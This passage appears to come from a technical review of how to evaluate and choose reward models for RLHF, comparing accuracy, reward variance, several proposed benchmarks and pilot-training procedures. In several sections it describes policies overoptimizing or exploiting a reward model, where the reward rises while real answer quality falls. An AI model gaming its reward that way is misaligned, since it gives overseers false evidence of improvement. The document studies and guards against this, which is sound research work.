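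Later experiments also show that accuracy alone doesn't determine the quality of the policy. Shang and colleagues trained each of four policies with 13 reward models, and the correlation between the reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4. None of these experiments shows that lower accuracy is itself an advantage. Razin and colleagues prove that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train policies quickly and others slowly.

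### The best reward model depends on the policy

The same reward model can suit one policy and not another, because reward variance depends on which answers a policy gives. Suppose one reward model scores an excellent answer X at 1 and everything else at −1, and a second does the same for a different excellent answer, Y. If a policy gives X 10% of the time and Y one time in a million, the first reward model has a variance of 0.36 and the second a variance of 0.000004, so training with the second will make almost no progress. The second is the better choice for a policy that gives Y 10% of the time and X one time in a million, so no ranking of reward models that ignores the policy can be right for both policies.

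Razin and colleagues tested this with six small policies and four public reward models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the gain in gold score for each combination, with each reward model's RewardBench score in the heading.

| Starting policy | GRM-Llama (90.9) | GRM-Gemma (88.4) | RM-Tulu (74.5) | RM-Gemma (65.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | **0.176** | 0.173 | 0.108 |
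| Pythia-2.8B | **0.167** | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | **0.320** | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | **0.272** | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | **0.124** | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | **0.099** | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The best reward model changes with the policy, but RewardBench would have been a decent guide here. Its top scorer gave the largest gain for four of the six policies, although one of those leads is within the margin of error. For the other two, the top scorer's gains were 13% and 16% smaller than the best available.

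In two comparisons in these results, the reward models were equally accurate on the policy's own answers, but the one with the higher variance gave the larger gain in only one case. With Llama-3.2-1B, GRM-Llama and RM-Tulu both had an accuracy of 73.7%, and RM-Tulu, which had the higher variance (0.600 against 0.562), gave the larger gain. With Pythia-1B, GRM-Llama and GRM-Gemma both had an accuracy of 70.0%, but the one with the lower variance (0.405 against 0.528) gave the larger gain. High variance also did not make up for low accuracy. RM-Gemma had the highest variance with every policy and the largest rise in its own score, but it was the least accurate on the policies' answers and gave the smallest gain in gold score for four of them.

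### Errors that do no harm and errors that help

Accuracy treats every wrong ordering as equally bad. Shang and colleagues instead classify errors by their effect on policy gradient training. Their theory assumes a simplified policy, a single prompt and exact gradients.

Suppose a policy answers a request for a proof with a complete proof (A) 2% of the time, a proof with a small gap (B) 58% of the time and a wrong proof (C) 40% of the time. The true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1 respectively, so the policy's average true reward is 0.084.

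| Effect of the error | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | The wrong score is still below the policy's starting average, and the answer isn't the best one | C scores −0.5 |
| Benign | The policy almost never gives the answer | An overrated answer has a probability of one in a billion |
| Beneficial | An above-average but mediocre answer that is more probable than the best one gets a low score | B scores −1 |
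| Harmful | A bad answer outscores the best one | C scores higher than A |
| Harmful | A bad answer that is more probable than the best one gets a score between the average and the best | C scores 0.9 |

Training lowers the probability of answers that score below the policy's average, and that average rises during training. A reward model's error in scoring a bad answer therefore usually has little effect on the trained policy if the answer still scores below the starting average.

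Reward model errors on rare answers are harmless only for a limited amount of training. In Shang and colleagues' guarantee, the probability that counts as negligible shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. This is consistent with overoptimization, in which a rare answer that the reward model overrates comes to dominate the policy's output after enough training.

Some reward model errors can speed up training. Each update changes an answer's logit in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the average reward, so a common mediocre answer (B) can gain faster than a rare excellent one (A). With the correct rewards, the first update raises B's logit by 0.415 and A's by 0.018. At a step size of 1, this lowers A's probability from 2.0% to 1.8%. The policy soon gives B nearly all the time, and learning stalls because almost all the sampled answers get the same score. If the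 reward model wrongly scores B at −1, A is the only answer above average, and its probability rises to 2.1% after the first update. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily large amount of training time if A is rare enough at the start.

The benefit also depends on how similarly the policy represents the answers. If it represents A and B in nearly the same way, learning to give B can help it learn to give A, so a low score for B may do harm.

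The example also shows a limit of reward variance as a predictor. The error cuts the starting variance from 0.78 to 0.08, yet it helps the policy reach the best answer sooner. Under the correct rewards, the variance starts high and falls later, when the policy settles on B. A developer who measured variance only at the start would have preferred the correct rewards, even though the policy takes longer to reach the best answer with them.

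In the last kind of error in the table, the best answer still has the highest score, but the policy stalls on a bad answer that scores almost as well. Shang and colleagues looked for this effect by training Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave half credit for following one instruction, and the other gave credit only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, half credit could lead the policy to learn only that one, while it learned both under the stricter reward. There were exceptions in which the policy quickly learned both with half credit and failed under the stricter reward. When the two instructions were about equally easy, both versions tended to work.

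### Does normalising the scores solve the problem?

GRPO, which compares a group of answers to the same prompt, usually subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For a group made up of A, B and C from the first example in this section, both the wide and the narrow scores become 1.22, 0 and −1.22, so the 20-fold difference in speed disappears.

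GRPO rescales rewards separately for each prompt, which weakens the variance argument considerably. Razin and colleagues slowed training by shrinking ArmoRM's scores on half of the prompts, and GRPO would largely undo that. Their own normalisation used one scale for all prompts, so the shrunken scores stayed small. With only two answers per group, as in their RLOO runs, GRPO's rescaling would remove the size of the gap between the two scores and leave only their order. Accuracy on the policy's own answers would then matter more than reward variance.

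Normalisation can also amplify errors. A random error of about 0.02 in the scores hardly matters next to the wide reward model's gaps of 0.40, but it is as large as the narrow one's gaps. After rescaling, GRPO would treat those errors as full-sized differences in quality. Rescaling also can't help when a good answer never appears in the group, or when a mediocre answer scores almost as well as the best one. Shang and colleagues used GRPO in the experiment with two instructions, and the policy still got stuck on the easier one.

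When Razin and colleagues repeated part of their public reward model experiment with GRPO, the best reward model still depended on the policy, but high variance didn't predict which one was best. For Pythia-1B, the best was again GRM-Gemma, which had the lowest variance of the four. Its gain was about twice GRM-Llama's (0.131 against 0.067). For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, GRM-Llama was best. For Llama-3.2-1B, RM-Tulu lost the lead it had under RLOO, and all four reward models finished within the margin of error.

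### Can reward variance explain the lineage effect?

In the PPO experiment by Malik and colleagues, reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were the best at choosing among the Tulu policy's answers, yet they trained some of the worst policies. Low reward variance could produce this pattern, because it slows PPO but has no effect on best-of-16 selection. The three policies also seem to have improved little during PPO, which fits this explanation. Their best checkpoints scored 54.5 to 56.4, compared with 54.1 for the starting policy.

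But Malik and colleagues didn't report reward variance for these runs, so the explanation is untested, and one of their results is weak evidence against it. On the Ties domain of RewardBench 2, where the score depends partly on the margin between right and wrong answers, the best Llama-based reward model trained on the combined data got 76.4%, and its Tulu-based counterpart got 60.6%. The Ties answers don't come from the Tulu policy, however, so the Llama-based model's margins might be smaller on that policy's own answers.

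The check with a weaker KL penalty doesn't settle the question either, because Malik and colleagues only lowered β from 0.05 to 0.0325. They found that the gap remained, though a weaker penalty should have narrowed it if low variance were the problem. But in the three-answer example, the same change would raise the narrow reward model's final share of A from 47% to 55%, still far below the wide one's.

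A difference in lineage doesn't always greatly reduce the gain from training. GRM-Gemma and GRM-Llama come from different model families, a larger mismatch than the one between Tulu and Llama 3.1 Instruct, which share a base model. Yet when Razin and colleagues trained four Llama policies with RLOO, the policies gained 85% to 101% as much with GRM-Gemma as with GRM-Llama. In Malik and colleagues' closest comparison, training with the two Llama-based reward models produced only 6% and 27% of the gain from the Tulu-based one.

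The choice of algorithm might explain some of this contrast. Unlike RLOO, PPO trains a value model, which predicts the score that an unfinished answer will eventually get. Developers often start the value model from the reward model's weights. If the reward model comes from a different lineage than the policy, the value model might predict the scores of the policy's answers poorly and so give the policy misleading updates. Nobody has tested this explanation on the RewardBench 2 runs.

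Another possible explanation is that reward models give slightly higher scores to answers from the model they were built from, or from its close relatives. Malik and colleagues found this when they had their reward models score answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. PPO with a Llama-based reward model could therefore push the Tulu policy towards Llama's style. Best-of-16 would not reveal this bias, because all 16 answers come from the Tulu policy. But it isn't clear why a slight bias towards a capable model's style would lower performance by almost six points.

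Reward variance may better explain the smaller loss with reward models trained only on Skywork data. Malik and colleagues attributed this loss to unfamiliar prompts, but the Tulu preference data also contains answers written by the starting policy. In Razin and colleagues' main experiment, reward models trained on more of the policy's own answers had higher variance and higher accuracy on those answers. Training on the policy's answers can't explain the Llama-based reward models' results, since all three were trained on the Tulu data.

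The theory of reward variance is therefore consistent with the lineage effect but doesn't yet explain it. A direct test would take little extra work, because the scores from the best-of-16 experiment are enough to estimate each reward model's variance on the Tulu policy's answers to the test prompts.

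## Which measurements predict better than plain accuracy?

Plain accuracy counts every misranked pair as one error, regardless of which policy the developer plans to train or how hard they plan to optimize it. Researchers have tried to improve on it by choosing test answers more carefully, scoring them with other formulas, reading the reward model's stated reasons and building benchmarks for narrower uses. Most of these alternatives predicted policy behaviour better than plain accuracy when their inventors tested them. But several of the gains are tiny, and the large ones come from small sets of reward models that the inventors picked or trained themselves.

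### Choosing better test answers

Wen and colleagues used a gold reward model instead of human labellers, so they could label as many new answers as they liked. They built many versions of a test set and checked which one best predicted the behaviour of the policies that their ten reward models produced.

One change was to use five answers per prompt instead of two. Five answers form ten pairs, so they show more about a reward model's ranking than a single pair. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each measure and the share of the gold model's gain that the policy achieved.

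| Measure | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two answers per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Accuracy, five answers per prompt | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Chatterjee's ξ, five answers per prompt | 0.677 | 0.688 |
| Expected calibration error, five answers per prompt | 0.173 | 0.063 |

Chatterjee's ξ, a 2020 statistic that measures how fully one ranking determines another, had the highest correlations of the nine measures tried on five answers. Calibration error, which compares a reward model's confidence with how often it is right, predicted almost nothing.

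The largest gain under PPO, from 0.642 to 0.688, is no larger than the spread reported around the two-answer figure (±0.047). For best-of-N, accuracy on the original RewardBench pairs had a correlation of 0.753, higher than any of the nine measures. Those pairs also have only two answers per prompt, so which answers are used seems to matter more than how many there are.

Extra answers also cost money. Ranking five answers by comparing two at a time takes about seven comparisons, so the budget for 700 single pairs pays for about 100 full rankings. Wen and colleagues simulated annotators who sometimes make mistakes and gave them a fixed number of comparisons. Adding answers per prompt improved the prediction of best-of-N results, although the benefit soon shrank when the budget was small. Adding answers made little difference to the prediction of PPO results.

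The most useful test pairs set a middling answer against a poor one for best-of-N, and a very good answer against a middling one for PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy further, so the reward model has to tell good answers from very good ones. This is plausible for PPO but a little odd for best-of-N, since choosing from 1,280 answers also returns only those with extreme scores.

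Wen and colleagues tested reward models on answers from four language models, one of which was the policy that the reward models would train. Accuracy on the policy's own answers was the best predictor of the four for PPO (0.648) but the worst for best-of-N (0.644). Razin and colleagues' experiments gave more reason to test on the policy's own answers. Their reward models differed in how many of those answers they had trained on, whereas Wen and colleagues' differed in label noise, which probably harms a reward model's judgement of any model's answers.

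Matching the test prompts to the later use improved prediction more clearly, at least for best-of-N. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with results in mathematics, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on other kinds of prompt. Under PPO, accuracy on mathematics was the worst of the five predictors of mathematics results, though accuracy on coding was still the best predictor of coding results. When Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o reword a growing share of the test prompts, the correlation with PPO results fell steadily.

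In 2025 Sunghwan Kim and others looked for test sets that reveal how badly a policy will overoptimize against a reward model. They recommended pairs of answers that differ in little besides correctness, several comparisons per prompt, and answers from a variety of models. They also warned that the designs that best tracked overoptimization could be worse at predicting some other results.

### Scoring the same answers differently

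Frick and colleagues kept their test answers fixed and used the Arena results of their nine DPO policies to compare ways of scoring those answers. They suggest that a reward model's ranking of 20 existing language models predicted so little because rankings of whole models are too coarse. A reward model could rank the 20 models correctly by recognizing the style of the better ones, but this would not help it choose among 16 answers from a single policy, as it had to in the experiment.

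For items with a right answer, the most consistent predictor was the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Before computing it, Frick and colleagues rescaled each prompt's scores to run from 0 to 1. Measures that imitate best-of-N, such as how often the reward model picks a right answer from 32 candidates, predicted less well. They might be more useful for algorithms with a greater risk of overoptimization, but Frick and colleagues tested only DPO.

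Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's scores in its weaker categories predicted its policy's performance better than its average score did. They put the scores in six categories, such as coding and hard prompts, on a common scale and then took a value near the bottom of each reward model's range as its overall score. The correlation with policy performance peaked at 0.80, compared with 0.77 for their main result. They argue that a policy can exploit any weakness in the reward model. That argument fits PPO better than DPO, which trains on a fixed set of answers.

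A difference of 0.03 means little with nine reward models. The rule also has mixed results on the six reward models in Ma and colleagues' study of personalized answers. Ranking them by their weakest topic instead of their average raises the correlation with best-of-16 results from 0.26 to 0.37, but lowers the correlation with PPO results from 0.37 to 0.26.

### Forgiving mistakes that training would ignore

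Shang and colleagues turned their theory of harmless errors into a measure called harm-aware accuracy. It forgives a wrong ranking if every worse answer scores below the average that the reward model gives to the policy's own answers. An item counts as correct when

highest score among the worse answers < max(score of the better answer, policy's average score)

Suppose the reward model gives the policy's answers to a prompt an average score of 0.5, and gives the better test answer 0.2 and the worse one 0.3. Plain accuracy counts this as an error, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because training would usually make both answers less likely. If the worse answer had scored 0.6, both measures would count an error.

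Shang and colleagues compared the two measures on their four policies and 13 reward models, running RLOO three times for every combination. Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher correlation with the policy's improvement than plain accuracy did. Picking the reward model with the best harm-aware accuracy also tended to lose less of the available gain than picking by plain accuracy. The pattern was similar when they changed the prompts, replaced the gold reward model, had a GPT model judge the policies or measured accuracy on RewardBench 2. But in the main experiment the correlation never reached 0.4, and for some combinations of policy and measure it was negative.

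They also tried giving less weight to items whose answers the policy would rarely write. This didn't consistently help, although in theory errors on rare answers should matter little.

Under harm-aware accuracy, a reward model that scores every test answer below the policy's average gets 100%, even if it orders them wrongly. This could happen when the policy is much stronger than the models that wrote the test answers, so the measure would need newer answers as policies improve. A developer must also recalculate it for each policy, but this takes far less computing than a training run.

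### Looking only at the highest-scoring answers

Under best-of-N sampling, a reward model's mistakes on low-scoring answers matter less as N grows. With N = 64, about half of the selected answers come from the top 1% of the score distribution. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes measuring "tail excess", the average quality of the highest-scoring answers to each prompt minus the average quality of all the answers to it. A negative tail excess means that the highest-scoring answers are worse on average than answers picked at random.

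For example, suppose a policy writes 32 answers, 16 of them right. The reward model ranks three wrong answers first, then the 16 right ones, then the other 13 wrong ones. It orders 208 of the 256 pairs of right and wrong answers correctly, an accuracy of 81%. But only one of its top four answers is right, so the tail excess is 25% − 50%, or −25 percentage points. If a developer draws three of the 32 answers at random, the one the reward model ranks highest is right 68% of the time. With eight answers this falls to 41%, and with all 32 to zero.

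Gui and colleagues calculated the tail excess of 13 reward models on the five correctness tests in PPE, using the top four of 32 answers. It was negative for six of the 65 pairs of model and test, all of them in coding. The largest loss in coding came from InternLM2-7B-Reward, whose top choice among 32 programs was correct 17 percentage points less often than a program picked at random.

They then used half of the data to measure tail excess and choose a limit on N, and the other half to test whether the limit helped. It clearly helped in nine of 130 tests. Tail excess identified those nine with an AUC of 0.983, but plain accuracy reached 0.972, and the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. Plain accuracy did well partly because the worst reward models in coding were bad at ranking generally. InternLM2-7B-Reward and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward get 44% and 49% of PPE's coding pairs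 right, which is worse than guessing.

Developers can use the top answers to decide where to stop increasing N. In the six combinations with a negative tail excess, limiting N raised the share of correct answers by an average of 9 percentage points over best-of-32. The method requires answers that someone has marked right or wrong. A measure based only on the spread of the top scores had an AUC of 0.355, worse than guessing.

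These results apply only to best-of-N, with N up to the 32 answers available. A bad result in coding doesn't rule out a reward model for other uses. The policy that Frick and colleagues trained with InternLM2-7B-Reward was the third best of their nine.

### Checking the reward model's reasons

The largest reported improvement comes from Lai and colleagues, who studied reward models that explain their verdicts. A policy trained with RRM-32B deteriorated, while one trained with Qwen3-14B did not, although the two reward models had nearly the same accuracy. To understand why, the researchers read the explanations and found that RRM-32B often reached the right verdict for a bad reason.

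They illustrate this with a user who says a presentation went terribly. One response is sympathetic and includes a bulleted list, and the other is clinical. A reward model that prefers the first response because of its list gets the item right, but PPO could then teach the policy to write lists instead of showing sympathy.

Lai and colleagues' fidelity score is the share of items on which both the verdict and the reasons are sound. The language model Gemini 3 Pro first wrote a reference explanation for each item, working from the correct label or, for the HelpSteer3 benchmark, from human reviewers' comments. It then judged whether the reward model had identified the same decisive differences. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave the right verdict for 74.7% of items, but 59.0% of those verdicts had unsound reasons:

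fidelity = 0.747 × (1 − 0.590) = 30.6%

Qwen3-14B scored 44.5%. Lai and colleagues compared fidelity with the average results of policies trained with PPO against seven reward models. The last two columns of the table leave out RRM-32B and are calculated from the published scores.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, all seven | Fidelity, all seven | Accuracy, six | Fidelity, six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
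| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE, human preference | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Fidelity still has the higher correlation when RRM-32B is excluded, but the gap is much smaller. Lai and colleagues trained four of the remaining six reward models and rewarded two of these for giving sound reasons as well as correct verdicts. Those two had the highest fidelity on HelpSteer3 and produced the two best policies.

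The other two reward models were trained only to give correct verdicts, the more usual method, and their fidelity scores on HelpSteer3 moved in the opposite direction to the policy's average. Training lowered Qwen3-14B's fidelity from 44.5% to 40.1%, but the policy's average rose from 59.1 to 59.4. It raised Qwen3-8B's fidelity from 39.5% to 40.4%, but the policy's average fell by 0.5 points. These changes are small enough to be chance. Even so, the high correlation clearly depends on RRM-32B and the two reward models trained to give sound reasons.

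The score also depends heavily on Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and graded the reward models against them. Its grades agreed well with human annotators' grades, but that check covered only 53 items. There may be several good reasons to prefer an answer, and a reward model's explanation may not reveal what determined its verdict. Reward models that output only a number have no explanation to grade.

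### Benchmarks for one purpose

A developer with a specific use in mind can also look for a benchmark that tests it. For example, *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced CARB, a benchmark of 8,576 prompts about ten cultures, covering common knowledge, values, safety and language. Each prompt has one suitable answer and three unsuitable ones, which were generated by language models given the wrong cultural reference material.

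CARB can rank models in the opposite order from M-RewardBench, a translation of the original RewardBench into other languages. On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of M-RewardBench, RRM-7B scores 79.9% and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 77.1%, but on the same languages in CARB, RRM-7B scores 40.9% and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 62.6%.

Zhang and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT by GRPO with 17 reward models and evaluated the policies on three multilingual tests of cultural knowledge and conversation. CARB scores had an R² above 0.6 with the policies' test results (a correlation of at least 0.77), compared with below 0.1 for M-RewardBench (a correlation weaker than 0.32). The difference between the benchmarks was similar for best-of-16 sampling with 20 reward models.

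This is some of the better evidence for an alternative benchmark, because it involves actual policy training and more reward models than most of these studies. The 17 reward models came from various base models, and the policy was the same one that did badly with reward models of a different lineage in the RewardBench 2 experiments. Lineage evidently did not hide the relationship here, perhaps because GRPO or the cultural tests are less sensitive to it.

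However, M-RewardBench was a weak comparison because its items don't test cultural knowledge. The result supports matching the benchmark to the intended use, but doesn't show that CARB is a better general benchmark. GPT-4o also rewrote or translated many of CARB's prompts and graded two of the three tests of the policies. If it makes the same errors about a culture in both roles, those errors could inflate the correlation.

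Ma and colleagues' Personalized RewardBench was less successful at predicting policy performance, although the comparison favoured it. The policies answered the benchmark's own questions, and the grader used the user criteria that had guided the benchmark's answers. The least accurate of the six reward models, InternLM2-1.8B, got 54% of the pairs right but gave the second-best results under both best-of-16 and PPO. PPO with this model raised the policy's average grade from 0.14 to 0.33, while PPO with InternLM2-20B, which was 66% accurate, lowered the grade to 0.08.

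Ma and colleagues also report NDCG, which depends mostly on whether a benchmark ranks the best reward models first. Their benchmark scored 0.92 for best-of-16 and 0.93 for PPO, compared with 0.66 to 0.70 for two older personalized test sets. With only six reward models, getting first place right is enough to score about this high. Under their formula, an order that puts the best model first and shuffles the rest averages 0.94, while a completely random order averages 0.70. The benchmark did put the best reward model first, which would happen by luck one time in six.

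### Have the gains held up on new reward models?

The table compares the main alternatives. The figures are correlations with policy results, except for tail excess, where they are AUCs for predicting whether a limit on N will help.

| Alternative | Reward models | Optimizer | Comparison measure | Alternative measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterjee's ξ on five answers | 10 | PPO | 0.64 | 0.69 |
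| Weaker prompt categories | 9 | DPO | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Harm-aware accuracy | 13 for each of four policies | RLOO | Usually lower | Below 0.4 |
| Tail excess | 13 on five tests | Best-of-N | 0.972 | 0.983 |
| Fidelity on HelpSteer3 | 7 | PPO | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| CARB | 17 | GRPO | Under 0.32 | Over 0.77 |
| Personalized RewardBench | 6 | PPO | 0.03 and 0.14 | 0.37 |

Some of the high correlations may be partly due to luck, since Frick and colleagues chose theirs from at least 74 combinations of metric and prompt category. The 0.80 for weaker categories also came from trying several cut-offs on the same nine reward models, so it needs to be tested on other reward models.

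Luck of this kind can't easily explain the correlation of 0.95 for fidelity, since a single unrelated measure would reach that value with seven reward models less than once in a thousand tries. But Lai and colleagues got the idea for the measure from the failure of RRM-32B, then counted the same reward model as evidence for it. A stronger test would fix the grading method in advance and apply it to reward models that had no part in its design.

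The checks on the other alternatives are also limited, and were done by the inventors themselves. Gui and colleagues used answers and reward models that other people had built. They tested their limits on separate data, but the reward models were the same in both halves. Shang and colleagues varied the prompts and the judge.

Lai and colleagues' experiment is an independent test of an earlier proposed measure, accuracy on PPE's human votes. That measure was the best predictor in Frick and colleagues' DPO experiment, but its correlation with Lai and colleagues' PPO results was only 0.22, or 0.65 without RRM-32B. Part of the drop may be because Lai and colleagues used PPO instead of DPO and judged the policies by automatic tests instead of votes from the website behind PPE.

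## How should a reward model be chosen when the score may mislead?

No alternative to plain accuracy has been shown to rank strong reward models reliably, but several quick checks can expose a weak one before anyone trains a policy. A developer can run those checks first and train policies only with the few candidates that pass. In *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar order to companies whose software learns which marketing message to send each customer. The purchase that matters in that setting may come weeks after the message. Their procedure rules out any candidate that clearly fails a check, and a candidate that passes every check must still go through a live test.

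### Start from the intended use

A reward model for best-of-N sampling only has to rank a good answer first, and RewardBench 2 scores predicted well how 113 reward models did at this. For PPO, the gaps between scores matter too, and the reward model has to stay reliable as the policy's answers change. Benchmarks have mostly predicted PPO results less well. The developer therefore has to choose the algorithm, and any settings that change how it uses the scores, before comparing reward models.

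*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained an open language model, and one of its comparisons shows how much such a setting can matter. The team trained a search agent with GRPO, using another language model's grades as the reward, once with the usual division by each group's standard deviation and once without it. The run without the division had higher pass rates on held-out questions at every comparison, 55.8% to 64.8% against 49.7% to 58.7%. The grades were noisy, and the division made a small, possibly accidental difference count as much as a real success. A reward model with noisy scores might likewise look poor with the division and acceptable without it.

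### Use the benchmark to discard candidates

In Malik and colleagues' PPO experiments, the deliberately poor reward models, which scored 41.4% or less on RewardBench 2, trained worse policies, while scores above about 50% brought no further gain. These results suggest a cut-off somewhere in the 40s for their policy. Strong reward models now score in the 80s, so a cut-off on the total score will eliminate few serious candidates.

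Scores in single domains can rule out more reward models. InternLM2-7B-Reward, for example, does worse than guessing on PPE's coding pairs, which is reason enough not to use it for a coding assistant.

Small differences in total score should not decide which reward model to use. If each item is treated as an independent right-or-wrong question, a RewardBench 2 score near 68% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. That is large for 1,865 prompts, because the smallest domains count as much as the largest in the total.

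### Take the recipe, not the checkpoint

Malik and colleagues advise that developers who plan to train a policy "take the recipe" of a top reward model instead of its checkpoint (the downloadable weights). The recipe is the preference data and training settings that produced those weights, which a developer can apply to a model from the policy's own lineage.

In Malik and colleagues' lineage comparison, rebuilding a reward model by using its recipe on the policy's own lineage lowered the benchmark score by a few points but trained a much better policy. Rebuilding also avoids a mismatch in how the reward model and the policy split text into units, called tokens. PPO is complicated to set up with such a mismatch, so they tested only reward models that split text in the same way as the policy.

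Some parts of a training recipe carry over to a different starting model better than others. Combining the Tulu and Skywork preference data gave a higher average score than either dataset alone for every starting model tested with all three options. But the gain over the better single dataset varied widely. It was 8.8 points for a reward model built from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and only 1.5 for one built from Tulu 3 8B SFT. Training on smaller samples of the data lowered the scores, and training for two passes instead of the usual one sometimes raised them. A developer who reuses a recipe on a different starting model should therefore test the resulting reward model like any other candidate.

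The prompts used to train the reward model also need to match those used to train the policy. If the policy will be trained on legal questions, the preference data should include some, since reward models trained only on Skywork's data did somewhat worse with prompts from Tulu's data.

Many developers who can't run PPO repeatedly can still rebuild a reward model, provided the original developer has published the data. Malik and colleagues, for example, trained 120 reward models but ran PPO with only 17. The evidence for matching lineages comes from only one policy trained with PPO, and reward models from other families worked well in experiments with RLOO and GRPO. A mismatch is therefore a good reason to run a pilot before committing to a reward model, but not to reject it outright. The downloaded checkpoint is usually good enough for best-of-N sampling.

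### Run best-of-N on the intended policy

The next check uses the policy's own answers. The developer collects a few hundred prompts like those users will send, samples 16 or more answers to each, and finds which answers each candidate reward model scores highest. People or automatic tests grade the answers once, and the same grades are used for every candidate. Adding another reward model then only requires scoring the answers with it.

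If the product will use best-of-N, a small best-of-N test tries the reward model in the same way the product will use it, so the test result should override the benchmark score. The test should use the same N as the product, because some reward models choose worse answers from a larger pool.

A developer who plans to train the policy can also use the same scores to calculate each candidate's accuracy on the policy's answers and its reward variance. A candidate that picks bad answers should be ruled out. One that picks good answers may still fail in training, as the Llama-based reward models did with the Tulu policy, so the best-of-N results shouldn't decide between the remaining candidates. Lee and colleagues similarly concluded that, for marketing software, two rewards that look equally good on a fixed set of past data can produce different results once the software starts learning from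 them, because one gives it useful feedback more often.

### Train short pilots for the finalists

All pilots should use the same starting policy, prompts and algorithm, and one should use the current reward model for comparison. Two runs with the same setup can differ by nearly a point by chance, so a one-point gap between single runs is weak evidence of a real difference. Running each finalist twice would show how much of a gap is due to chance.

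The reward model must not grade its own pilot, because its score can rise whether or not the answers improve. Checkable tests, human votes or a judge built from a different language model can do the grading. A language model judge brings a risk of its own, for which Schultzberg gives an invented example. A judge recognizes 90% of the good answers from an old system but only 87% of those from a new one, perhaps because it dislikes their style. It also passes 5% of the bad answers from either system. The new system really gives good answers more often, 65% of the time against 63%. The judge would pass

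old system: 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%

new system: 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%

A real gain of 2 points looks like a small loss, and testing on more prompts only makes the wrong result more precise. The remedy is to have people label a sample of answers from both systems, then measure how often the judge agrees with their labels for each system.

Human labels are expensive, so it matters which prompts people label. In *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, Lee and Kosorok (2026) study a related problem and take a limited number of true measurements where the competing policies disagree and the surrogate leaves the most doubt. In pilots, this means having people judge responses to the prompts that the finalists' policies answer differently.

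### Would a smaller model do for the pilots?

Pilot runs on a small policy may lead a developer to choose the wrong reward model for a large one, because the best reward model depends on the policy being trained. Developers may be tempted to use a small policy anyway because pilots on a large one are expensive.

The experiments by Razin and colleagues allow a rough check of whether a smaller policy can be used to choose a reward model for a larger one. Their six policies came from three series, each with one policy of about 1 billion parameters and one of about 3 billion. In two of the three series, the reward model that was best for the smaller policy was not best for the larger one. Choosing by the smaller policy would have given up 16% of the available gain for Pythia and 9% for Llama 3.2. Choosing by RewardBench score would have picked the best reward model for all three larger policies.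 But in every series, the reward model that did worst with the smaller policy also did worst with the larger one.

That is very little data, and some of the differences are within the margin of error. It suggests using small pilots, like the benchmark, to rule out reward models rather than to rank them. The step from 1 to 3 billion parameters is also much smaller than the step from a typical research model to a commercial one, so the objection is probably stronger in practice than these figures imply.

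A short run on the full-size policy is a better pilot than a long run on a small one, but it favours reward models that improve the policy quickly, and it can miss a later decline. In one of the runs by Raychev and colleagues, the policy peaked and then declined sharply, so stopping a pilot near the peak would have led to choosing the judge that caused the decline. Where the budget allows, a pilot should continue until the policy's KL divergence from its starting point is about as large as it will be in the full run.

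### Confirm with a full run

During the full run, the developer should save copies of the policy and test them at intervals on the outside measures. If the reward keeps rising while those measures stall or fall, the policy has probably begun to exploit the reward model, and the developer should stop and go back to an earlier copy. The developer could not detect this from the reward curve alone, as the failed run with RRM-32B showed.

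Whoever picks the best copy by its test results should report its quality on a different test. Otherwise the luck that helped it get chosen will also inflate its reported score.

### An example from practice

Chang and colleagues followed parts of this procedure. They trained GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a model with 106 billion parameters, in eight stages and used a learned reward model only in the last stage. They placed easily exploited rewards late in the sequence, which limited how long the policy trained against them.

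Chang and colleagues chose Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B because it was openly available, which let other teams reproduce the work, and because it needed no new human labels. Another model in its series, the Llama-based version of the same size, scores higher on RewardBench 2 in Malik and colleagues' list (84.1% against 78.4%). Answers had grown longer during the earlier stages without becoming correspondingly more useful, so Chang and colleagues added a length penalty that lowered positive scores for overlong answers and left negative scores unchanged.

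The team chose its training prompts through trial runs. Of three candidate datasets, the public dataset HelpSteer3 looked the most promising on one offline measure, the average gap between the reward model's scores for chosen and rejected answers. The gap was 6.7 points for HelpSteer3 and 4.2 for another dataset, HH-RLHF. But when the team trained on HelpSteer3 prompts, the reward rose slowly and the policy got worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions. Training on the full set of HH-RLHF prompts also made the policy worse, mainly at coding and following instructions. The team removed examples with missing or broken answers from that set and trained on the remaining 75,815 prompts.

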